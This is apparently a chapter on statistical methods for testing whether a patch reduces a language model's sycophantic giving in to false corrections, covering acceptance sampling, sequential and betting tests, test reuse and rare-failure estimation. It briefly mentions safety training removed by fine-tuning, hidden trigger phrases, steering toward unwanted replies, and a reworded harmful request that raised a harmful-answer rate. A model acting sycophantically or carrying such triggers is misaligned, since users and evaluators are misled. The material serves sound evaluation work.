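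If the invented developer had decided to accept a patch only when the model had no failures in 1,000 probes, this patch would have passed. That is good evidence about this patch, but applying the rule to every patch would reject 63% of models with a failure rate of 0.1%, the target. Allowing up to three failures in 1,000 probes would reject only 2% of those models, while still accepting only 1% of models with a failure rate of 1%.

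The number of probes depends on how low the limits are and how far apart they are. Lowering both limits tenfold, to 0.01% and 0.1%, raises the sample to about 6,300 and leaves the acceptance number at two. If the RQL stays at 1% but the acceptable rate rises to 0.5%, the developer needs about 3,140 probes and an acceptance number of 22, because good and bad models then give similar results.

A small change in a sampling plan can roughly double the risk of accepting a bad lot. Minitab's *What is acceptance sampling?* describes a buyer of 10,000 microchips who sets an AQL of 1.5% and an RQL of 5%, with a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%. The software calculates a sample of 209 chips with up to six defects allowed. The AQL table gives a sample of 200 with up to seven allowed, but that plan accepts a lot that is 5% defective 21% of the time instead of 10%.

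### Should a plan ever tolerate a failure?

Plans with an acceptance number of zero are appealing because they need the fewest probes for a given RQL, and nobody has to justify releasing a model that failed a probe. ISO uses them for most of the lowest limiting qualities in its tables for isolated lots. For lots of more than 500,000 items and a limiting quality of 0.05%, an inspector checks 4,601 items and allows no defects. For the same lots at a limiting quality of 0.8%, the inspector checks 1,250 items and allows up to five defects.

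The drawback of a zero-acceptance plan is that a single failed probe fails the model, so even an excellent model will probably fail a long enough test. The 1989 military standard therefore let buyers use a plan that tolerated one defect in a larger sample. For an AQL of 0.1%, the buyer has to inspect 500 items instead of 125, but both sides benefit. The larger plan accepts a lot at the AQL about 91% of the time instead of 88%, and a lot that is 1% defective only 4% of the time instead of 28%.

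Tolerating a failure in the sample also does not mean approving of it. The Department of Defense stated that an AQL gives a contractor no right to supply any defective item. A developer who finds two failures in 628 probes can accept the patch and still read both transcripts. If they have something in common, such as a user who claims to be a doctor, the developer has found something that a count of two would have hidden. (Revising the patch in response creates a new model that needs its own test, which the next section discusses.)

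Failures also differ in seriousness. The military standard distinguishes critical defects, which could endanger people, from major and minor ones, and lets buyers set a different AQL for each group. In the invented example, agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia is embarrassing, but agreeing to a wrong dose of a medicine could be dangerous. A developer could tolerate two failures in 628 probes about geography and none in a separate, longer test about medicines. If the developer counted both kinds together, a model could pass with a dangerous failure under a limit meant for trivial ones.

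### Double sampling

A double sampling plan begins with a smaller sample. If the result is clearly good or bad, the inspector stops. Otherwise, the inspector takes a second sample and judges the combined total.

The Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is designed to reject lots with 10% or more defects nine times out of ten. For a lot of 401 to 10,000 items, the inspector checks 34, accepts the lot if there are no defects and rejects it if there are four or more. With one, two or three defects, the inspector checks another 34 and accepts the lot if the total is at most three. A lot that is exactly 10% defective passes about 9% of the time, which meets the plan's target. When only 1% of the items are defective, inspectors check about 44 on average. A single-sample plan that also accepts up to three defects and has a consumer's risk of 10% would always require checking 65.

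The same method can shorten the patch test. The developer runs 350 probes, accepts the patch if none fails and rejects it if three or more fail. If one or two fail, the developer runs another 350 and accepts the patch if no more than two probes fail in total. This plan keeps both risks below 5% at the developer's original limits. At a true failure rate of 0.1% or 1%, it needs 451 probes on average, 28% fewer than the single plan's 628. The saving is smaller for models with failure rates between those limits, because they need the second round more often. The maximum test length also rises to 700 probes.

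Whether running fewer probes is worth the trouble depends on how much work each probe takes. The developer may prefer to run all 628 if a program writes and grades them, but avoiding 177 is a real gain if a person has to read every reply. Sequential plans, which the next section covers, take the idea further by having the tester check after every item whether to stop.

### Acceptance plans outside the factory

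Health workers have used the same arithmetic for decades in a method called lot quality assurance sampling. The "lot" might be a district, and a "defect" a child who has missed a vaccination. In 1996 the World Health Organization recommended the method for surveys of childhood immunization. It lets a supervisor decide which districts need help without measuring each district's coverage precisely.

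Suppose a supervisor samples 19 children in each district and accepts the district if at least 13 are vaccinated (n = 19, c = 6). A district with 80% coverage passes 93% of the time, and one with 50% coverage passes 8% of the time. Nineteen children are enough because the two limits, 20% and 50% unvaccinated, are far apart and neither is small. The patch developer needs 628 probes to separate 0.1% from 1%, even though the higher limit is ten times the lower one.

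The closest application of acceptance sampling to language models is in checking the data that people label to train and test them. Project managers often have an expert check a small sample of the labels, without any statistical reason for its size. Klie and colleagues proposed using acceptance sampling to decide whether a batch of labels is good enough. They found that it could reduce the number of labels checked by up to 50% compared with the more usual approach of estimating the error rate to within a chosen margin.

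Most of that saving comes from stopping early. The researchers simulated inspections of CoNLL 2003, a dataset of sentences in which people had marked names. About 6.4% of the sentences contain errors. With an acceptable error rate of 1% and a rejectable rate of 3%, a fixed-size plan required checking 585 sentences, while estimating the error rate required at least 803. A sequential plan required only 92 on average, because errors were frequent enough to settle the decision early. With limits of 2% and 5%, the fixed-size plan required 278 sentences and the estimate 288, so choosing to accept or reject instead of estimating saved almost nothing by itself.

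On IMDB, a set of film reviews with an error rate of about 2%, the fixed plan with the relaxed limits needed 305 checks, while the smaller estimate needed 260. With the stricter limits, the error rate lay between the acceptable and rejectable rates, and repeated samples gave a mixture of acceptances and rejections. A plan should behave this way between its limits, but a manager who drew only one sample would get a firm verdict with no sign that another sample might have reversed it.

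The researchers counted whole sentences in CoNLL 2003, not individual names, because the formulas assume independent errors and labels in the same sentence often depend on one another. Counting every name would have increased the sample size more than the information in it.

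## Can testing stop early, and what if the patch is revised and tested again?

The fixed plan in the previous section takes 628 probes, even if the first 400 all pass. A developer will often want to stop sooner, and can do so safely with a rule designed for early stopping. Without such a rule, a developer who stops when the results look good will accept bad patches more often than the stated risk. Revising a patch and testing it again causes a similar problem, because each new test gives a bad patch another chance to pass.

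### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the best-known rule of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test. Wald developed it to make factory inspection more efficient. After each item, the inspector updates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under another. The inspector stops when the ratio reaches an upper or a lower boundary.

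For the invented patch, the two hypotheses use the limits from the fixed plan. A good model fails 0.1% of probes, and a bad one fails 1%. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by the ratio of the two models' pass rates, 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each failure divides it by ten, because a bad model is ten times as likely to fail a probe. With a 5% risk of each error, the developer accepts the patch when the score reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and rejects it when the score falls to 1/19.

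If no probe fails, the score reaches 19 after 326 probes. Each failure costs about 254 more passes, because it takes that many to multiply the score by ten again. One failure is never enough to reject the patch, but two can be:

| Failures so far | Passes needed to accept | Reject if the latest failure comes within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | – |
| 2 | 835 | the first 183 passes |
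| 3 | 1,089 | the first 437 passes |

Wald's approximate formulas give an average test length of about 393 probes for a good model and 188 for a bad one. They assume the score stops exactly on a boundary, but a failure usually pushes the score well past the lower boundary. An exact calculation gives about 415 and 250, still far fewer than 628. If the patch had done nothing and the model still failed 8% of the time, the developer would find out after about 25 probes.

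The boundaries limit the risks because every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as probable for a good model as for a bad one. A bad model's chance of acceptance is therefore at most 1/19 of a good model's, and since a good model's can't exceed 100%, a bad model's can't exceed 5.3%. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of rejecting a good model. In this example, the actual risk is about 5.1% for accepting a bad model and 2.3% for rejecting a good one. A developer who wants the risk of accepting a bad model to be below 5% can raise the upper boundary to 20, and acceptance then takes 332 clean probes instead of 326.

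Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two risks needs fewer items on average at either of the two rates. Models with failure rates between those two take longer to test, about 530 probes on average at a rate of 0.4%, and a single test has no maximum length. Stopping early also gives a less precise estimate of the failure rate. The invented developer could have accepted the patch after 326 clean probes, but needed all 1,000 to bring the upper bound down to 0.30%.

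Factory inspectors can look up such plans in ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), which ISO confirmed as current in 2024. Its tables are organized by the producer's and consumer's risk points, so they avoid the problem with AQL described in the previous section. Inspectors may also use them for a single lot if the lot is large and its expected defect rate is well below 10%.

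### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a developer wants 299 clean probes, the number that rules out a 1% failure rate, and restarts the count after each failure, perhaps with an excuse such as a badly worded probe. A model that fails 1% of the time will produce 299 clean probes in a row after about 1,900 probes on average. About 19 of those 1,900 will have failed, but a report that covers only the last 299 will look the same as a report on a good model.

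A developer can make a subtler version of this mistake even when counting every failure. The previous section listed three fixed plans that each hold the consumer's risk at 5%: no failures in 299 probes, at most one in 473, and at most two in 628. A developer might try the first and, if the model fails, carry on to the second and then the third. A model with a 1% failure rate then has three chances to pass, so its total chance of passing is 9.3%, and further extensions raise it more. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a significant result, even if there is nothing to find.

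Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this back to 1940, when William Feller noticed it in research on extra-sensory perception. The statistician Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The warnings have had little effect. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. A well-known study of "power posing" was run this way. Its lead author, who later disowned its conclusion, recalled testing about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way, which had seemed like a way to save money.

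### Testing by betting

Ramdas and colleagues argue that statisticians should give researchers methods that let them look at their data whenever they like, instead of only disapproving when they do. Their methods treat a test as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the sceptic makes a lot of money, the hypothesis is probably false.

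To test the patch, the sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the model fails at least 1% of the time. The odds are fair if the failure rate is exactly 1%, and the sceptic loses money on average if the rate is higher. Jean Ville published a proof in 1939 that the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 in a fair game is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore accept the patch as soon as the sceptic has 20 units, no matter how often anyone has checked the results or why testing stopped. The sceptic's current money divided by the starting money is called an e-value.

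The sceptic's bets determine how quickly the money reaches 20. Staking everything on "this model never fails" multiplies the money by 1/0.99 at each pass, so it reaches 20 after 299 clean probes. This is the ordinary zero-failure test. A single failure loses all the money, and later passes can't recover it.

If the sceptic bets on a failure rate of 0.1%, the model needs 332 probes without a failure to pass the test, but a failure loses only nine tenths of the money. With one failure, the model needs 586 successful probes in total. Each probe multiplies the money by the same factor as Wald's score, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that the betting test is Wald's test without the boundary for rejection. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% always passes the test eventually, after about 445 probes on average. A bad model will probably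 never pass, so the developer has to decide when to give up.

The sceptic can also split the money between strategies. With half bet on "never fails" and half on a 0.1% failure rate, the total reaches 20 after 313 probes with no failures. A single failure loses the half bet on "never fails", and the sceptic then needs 663 passes in total to reach 20.

Running such a bet against every possible failure rate gives a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid at every sample size at once. It excludes each rate against which the sceptic has made 20 units. If the sceptic always bets on a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 clean probes rule out rates above 0.40%, compared with 0.30% for the fixed-size calculation. With one failure, the limits are 0.57% and 0.47%. The confidence sequence has higher limits because it allows testing to stop at any point.

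Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by using Bayesian methods, which combine the results with a prior, a statement of what someone believed beforehand. Ramdas and colleagues agree that planned peeking does no harm if the prior really does express those beliefs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of changes in statistical practice, warns that the wider claim of immunity to stopping rules holds only under specific conditions. (A later section uses priors to judge the patch.)

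### Sequential tests on language models

Researchers have started to use these methods on language models, mainly because testing has become expensive. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) applies them to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and may act differently each time. Detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a trial, one check after a software update would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In experiments with five models and three scenarios, Wald's test cut the number of trials by 78%. Bhardwaj also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few trials to decide, so a short test without failures need not count as a pass.

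Other projects reduce different parts of the work. *ConSol* (2025) repeatedly samples a model's answers to one question and uses Wald's test to stop once the most common answer is clearly ahead of the second. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the results so far to choose the next prompt. Checking the score after every reply takes some computation, but *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that the savings often outweigh it.

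Zhou and colleagues also let the tester choose each new case based on earlier results. The tester bets that the system performs below some standard on a particular kind of input, and can switch to another kind at any time. They tried this on a system that extracts information, such as whether a patient has stable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the standard set at 83%, an automatic tester given no information about the categories learned from the queries to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations with another dataset, a tester who already knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases.

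For the patch, this would let a developer who notices a failure with an angry user test more cases with angry users without invalidating the test. But probes chosen this way can't estimate the average failure rate, because they over-represent difficult cases. Justifying a pass is also much harder than justifying a fail. Zhou and colleagues prove that a tester who has set a budget for finding a weakness can't usefully declare a pass before using it up. In their simulations, testers who fixed their sampling in advance often passed systems that had a serious weakness. Those passes correctly described the particular audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the systems were sound.

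A sequential test can also look for side effects. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to a model before and after fine-tuning and score both sets of replies for a behaviour such as toxicity. They then bet that a small neural network can tell the two sets of scores apart. They removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each along the way. Even for the versions closest to the original Llama 3 8B, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

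They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five groups of ordinary tasks, and its average toxicity rose. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A developer could run the same kind of test on the invented patch to see whether it had changed the model's behaviour elsewhere, with a tolerance for changes too small to matter. Richter and colleagues caution that their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase that sets off bad behaviour, so it could also miss a patch that fails only when a user claims to be a doctor.

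Sequential tests need independent probes too. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand financial charts, groups related items into independent blocks and places one bet on each block. If each of the invented developer's 20 families counted as a block, there would be 20 bets instead of 1,000.

### Testing a revised patch

When a patch fails its test, the developer usually revises it and tries again. The revised model is a new model, so its score has to start from 1. Passes by the old version are weak evidence about the new one, since even a small change in training may alter how the model replies.

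Suppose a developer makes ten patches in a row, all of which leave a failure rate of 1%, and tests each with fresh probes at a consumer's risk of 5%. Each patch has a 95% chance of failing its test. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or 60%, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

The first nine failed attempts matter when judging the tenth, even if each patch is tested on fresh probes. A bad tenth patch still has only a 5% chance of passing, whatever happened earlier, but the developer releases whichever patch passes, so anyone who relies on the release should care about the whole series. Nine failures also suggest that this developer's patches tend to be bad, and if they are all bad, any patch that passes is bad too.

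The developer can keep the risk for the whole series at 5% by dividing it among the attempts. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes 528 clean probes instead of 299. In the betting version, the sceptic starts each attempt with a tenth of a unit and still has to reach 20. If the sceptic bets on a failure rate of 0.1%, that takes 586 clean probes.

A developer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can use shares that keep shrinking. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025), which concerns when a model has generated enough text to answer a question, uses this formula for its restarts:

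share of attempt j = 6δ / (π² × j²)

Here δ is the total risk. However many attempts there are, the shares never add up to more than δ. With a total of 5%, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes:

| Attempt | Risk allowed | Clean probes needed | With ten equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 348 | 528 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 | 528 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 567 | 528 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 806 | 528 |

The shrinking shares suit a developer who expects to succeed within two attempts. From the third attempt on, ten equal shares need fewer probes, but they allow only ten attempts.

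### Reusing the same probes

Writing hundreds of new probes for every attempt takes work, so a developer may want to reuse the old ones. Suppose a model with a 1% failure rate fails three of 299 probes. The developer reads the three transcripts, adds those cases to the training data and runs the same 299 probes on the new version. That version will pass if it has learned those three cases and handles the others as before, even if its failure rate on other inputs is still close to 1%. The consumer's risk has then risen from 5% to nearly 100%, far worse than the 40% above.

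Reuse can mislead even if nobody trains on the probes. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst trying to predict a random label from 10,000 variables, so no method could be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, and kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets. A predictor built from 500 of these variables scored over 63% on the held-out cases but no better than chance on fresh ones. The analyst used the held-out cases only to check each variable, but that was enough to fit the predictor to them.

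Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can't see the held-out data directly but can submit questions, such as how accurate a predictor is. If the training and held-out sets give similar answers, the algorithm returns the training answer. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering questions. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63%. But the reported accuracy could be off by as much as four percentage points, which would be too imprecise to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

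For a patch, it is simpler to keep the probes sealed. Someone other than the developer holds them, tests each new version on them and reports only whether it passed. Dwork and colleagues show that the damage from reuse depends on how many series of answers the developer could have received. If the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so only one series is possible before each attempt. The third patch, for example, is whatever the developer would have made after two failures, regardless of which probes are in the set. Dividing the 5% by ten is therefore still enough, and the same 528 sealed probes can be used for all ten attempts.

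A developer who keeps patching after a pass can get a mix of passes and failures, which is more informative than the results from stopping at the first pass. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, for medical software, where good test data is scarce. With ten updates, there are 1,023 possible combinations of an update and the verdicts before it. Dividing the 5% equally among them would require 988 clean probes for each update.

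Feng and colleagues point out that equal division is stricter than necessary, because successive versions of a model tend to be similar and so pass or fail together. When an update passes, their methods also transfer its share of the allowed risk to later updates. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more good updates than equal division while controlling the risk of approving a bad one.

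Sealing the probes means giving up the transcripts of the failures, which are often the most useful thing a test produces. A developer can keep a separate open set for finding out what is wrong and use the sealed set only for the verdict. If someone does open the sealed set to investigate a failure, those probes should move to the open set, and fresh ones should replace them. (A later section looks at what happens when developers train on data that resembles the test.)

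Readers also need to know how many versions the developer tested. If the hypothetical patch was the first, 1,000 probes without a failure put its failure rate below 0.30% with 95% confidence. If it was the tenth, and each version was tested on 1,000 fresh probes, keeping 95% confidence across all ten raises the bound to 0.53%.

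## How can failures too rare to appear in the test be estimated?

After 1,000 probes without a failure, the hypothetical developer can be fairly confident that the patched model gives in to false corrections less than 0.30% of the time, but can't tell whether it does so once in 500 conversations or once in 100,000. If users make a million false corrections a day, those rates would produce 2,000 and 10 failures a day, respectively.

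Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 probes with no failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating such a rate to within about a tenth takes ten million probes. The precision depends on how many failures the test finds. A count of 100 failures typically varies by chance by about ten, or a tenth, and at a rate of one in 100,000 it takes about ten million probes to find that many.

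This problem remains even with realistic prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how common a behaviour is on prompts like those of real users, but becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. Other methods need fewer probes, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing ones.

### Sampling the same prompt many times

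A prompt that passes once may fail on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sampling many replies to the prompt and calculating the fraction that fail.

Suppose the patched model fails 0.1% of the time. It might always fail on one prompt in 1,000, or it might fail once in 1,000 tries on every prompt. In both cases, a developer who tries 1,000 prompts once each has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The developer can distinguish the two cases by sampling each prompt repeatedly. The difference matters because a few bad prompts may share a cause that more training examples could fix, whereas a small risk on every prompt gives the developer nothing specific to repair.

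In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They sampled five replies to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all replies, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate over all replies, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
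| Prompts with no failure in 5 replies | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts that failed in the longer run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five replies per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate, but they missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and most of Gemma's. A developer who only wants the overall rate should therefore spread a fixed number of replies across many different prompts, and collect many replies per prompt only to find out which prompts are risky.

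Deep sampling takes less compute if the developer knows which prompts to sample. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-reply results to rank the prompts that had shown no failures. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well. The invented developer has no failures from the patched model, but could try ranking prompts by their similarity to the 80 that the unpatched model failed.

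Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on 90 prompts. Some prompts failed only intermittently even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Estimates settled after about 20 to 50 replies per prompt, but these models had failure rates of several percent. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass 50 in a row 95% of the time.

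*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

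Grader errors also accumulate in tests like these, because a single false alarm makes a prompt look unsafe. If a grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe prompt has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 replies. With 150 replies per prompt, one false alarm per 4,000 replies would make 3.7% of safe prompts look unsafe, almost as high as Gemma's rate of hidden failures. Broadwater and Broadwater's grader agreed with a human on 80% of 200 replies. Someone needs to read the flagged replies here too.

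An elicitation probability also applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Llama's chance of a harmful answer at about one in eight million, so a million samples of that wording would probably have included no harmful answers. The chance was 28% for the worst of the 25 rewrites, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

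### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

If a few of the tested prompts are riskier than the rest, they may show how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. Jones and colleagues use this idea to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
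3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note what share of the prompts scored at least that high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share plotted against the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Suppose the invented developer measures 1,000 prompts. The riskiest fails 1% of the time and the tenth riskiest 0.1%, which gives scores of −1.53 and −1.93. One prompt in 100 scores at least −1.93, and one in 1,000 scores at least −1.53, so making the share ten times smaller raises the score by about 0.41. If the other eight scores lie on the same line, every further tenfold step adds another 0.41:

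| Number of prompts | Failure rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In this theory, the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight at high scores. They argue that this assumption is plausible for language models, but the theory does not guarantee that it holds.

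They tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by factors in the thousands on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

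Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A developer can calculate this from the model's word probabilities without sampling any replies, so the method can be used even when no probe has failed. The invented developer could calculate the probability that the model replies "You're right, the capital is Sydney" to each prompt, and extrapolate from the highest values. But this would miss replies that give in with different wording. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, Jones and colleagues correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

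The method assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A later section covers what happens when they don't. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would go well beyond the evidence. Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of worst-case risk, but they used 30% of their prompts to predict the other 70%, which provides only a weak test of extrapolation.

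A patch could make the tail depart from the straight line even if the distribution stays the same. Suppose the patch works well on almost everything but has no effect when the false correction is in an attached document, and one conversation in 50,000 contains such a document. The 1,000 test prompts would probably include none, so the ten highest scores would all come from prompts where the patch works. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to make its tail risk easier to forecast.

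### Searching for failures and reweighting them

A tester who searches where failures are most likely will overestimate how common they are. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each probe by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the tester's distribution.

Suppose one false correction in 1,000 comes from a user who claims to be a doctor. The patched model gives in to 10% of these users and to nobody else, so its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary probes, the developer would expect only one such user and would probably see no failure. If half of the 1,000 probes instead come from users who claim to be doctors, about 50 will fail. These users are now 500 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimate is therefore 50/500, or 0.1, failures per 1,000 probes, which matches the true rate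 of one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need over 500,000 probes for the same precision.

In this example the developer knew where failures were likely. Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find this out. They turned the names and numbers in school mathematics problems into parameters, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The method starts by drawing versions at random, then makes the parameter values of the versions the model got wrong more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it mixes the resulting distribution with the original one, so that no version becomes too unlikely, and calculates the weighted estimate.

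This saves work only if failures are concentrated, and in these experiments they often were. On a problem about how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. When asked for two sevenths of 84, the model answered 12 instead of 24. In examples from two other models, a single parameter value accounted for 86% of the errors in one and 81% in the other.

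The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, though many were only a few-fold. The 156-fold result counted an answer as wrong only if a majority vote of 16 attempts did not give the right answer. Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a particular input causes repeatedly. With a vote of four attempts, the saving on the same problem was at most 1.3-fold. Users of the patched model get a single reply rather than a vote, so the invented developer should expect savings nearer the lower end.

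To apply the method, the developer would describe false corrections by parameters such as the topic, the user's tone and the number of objections. They would also need to know how common each combination of these is in real use, because the weights depend on it.

### When the patch leaves no failures to learn from

The cross-entropy method uses the failures it finds to adjust its sampling distribution. If a round produces none, the distribution stays the same and the next round consists of ordinary probes again. Where Kim and colleagues found no errors in a million samples, they could report only an ordinary upper bound on the error rate, 0.00053% at 99% confidence. With a patched model that has just passed 1,000 probes, the method may never find a first failure to learn from.

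The developer could run the search on the unpatched model, which fails 8% of the time, and then test the patched model on the inputs it finds. This assumes that the patched model's remaining failures occur on inputs similar to those that caused the old ones. Kim and colleagues suggest using such failure-prone inputs as training data for targeted fixes, but after such a fix, the search would find the same inputs that the patch was trained on.

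A more promising option is to reweight replies instead of prompts. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards the unwanted behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample replies from the steered model and weight each one by how probable it is under the original model relative to the steered one. For harmful requests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. In a test of sycophancy with 20 leading prompts and two models, it was also more accurate than ordinary sampling, especially when sycophantic replies were rare.

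The invented developer already has a worse version, the unpatched model. The developer can collect that model's failing replies and calculate how probable each one is under the patched model. If every one had become 5,000 times less probable, the estimated failure rate would be 8%/5,000, or about one in 60,000, even if nobody had seen the patched model fail. The estimate will be too low if the patched model now gives in using subtler words that the unpatched model almost never used, because the sample will probably contain no such replies. The method also needs the word probabilities of both models, which outside testers often lack.

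In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate failure probabilities without needing any examples of failure. They choose a measurable signal that tends to accompany the failure, then train a copy of the model to produce more of it without straying too far from the original. For an agent that deletes important data, the signal might be the probability of issuing a delete command. For the patch, it might be the probability of repeating the user's wrong answer. They tested the method on over 300 events whose true probabilities they could check, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their simplest setting, where the event was specific words appearing in the text, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used for training. But the error margin needed to cover 95% of repeated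 estimates still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. The experiments used GPT-2 Small and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters, both tiny by current standards.

Yang and colleagues warn that consistent weights in the sample can't show that it covers every route to failure. If the signal ignores one route, such as agreeing with the user without repeating the wrong answer, training may make that route harder to find. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for rare outputs that alters a reply piece by piece and keeps the changes that bring it closer to the target. When Yang and colleagues tried this search on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them. An estimate of zero from such a search is therefore weaker evidence than a run of ordinary probes that finds no failures, because the ordinary probes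 at least give an upper bound on the failure rate.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead of building a second one. They regularly shift their sampling towards half-finished replies that look likely to end in a failure. The tester still needs some way to recognize these replies.

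### What an adaptive campaign is worth

Developers often look for rare failures by having a skilled person or another model try to cause them. The tester tries a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts the next prompt. This process can prove that a failure is possible.

A campaign that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If an expert makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The attempts are not independent draws from any distribution, so the developer can't put n = 100 into the formula for a clean run. A second trial must start over with a different tester or random seed and use no information from the first.

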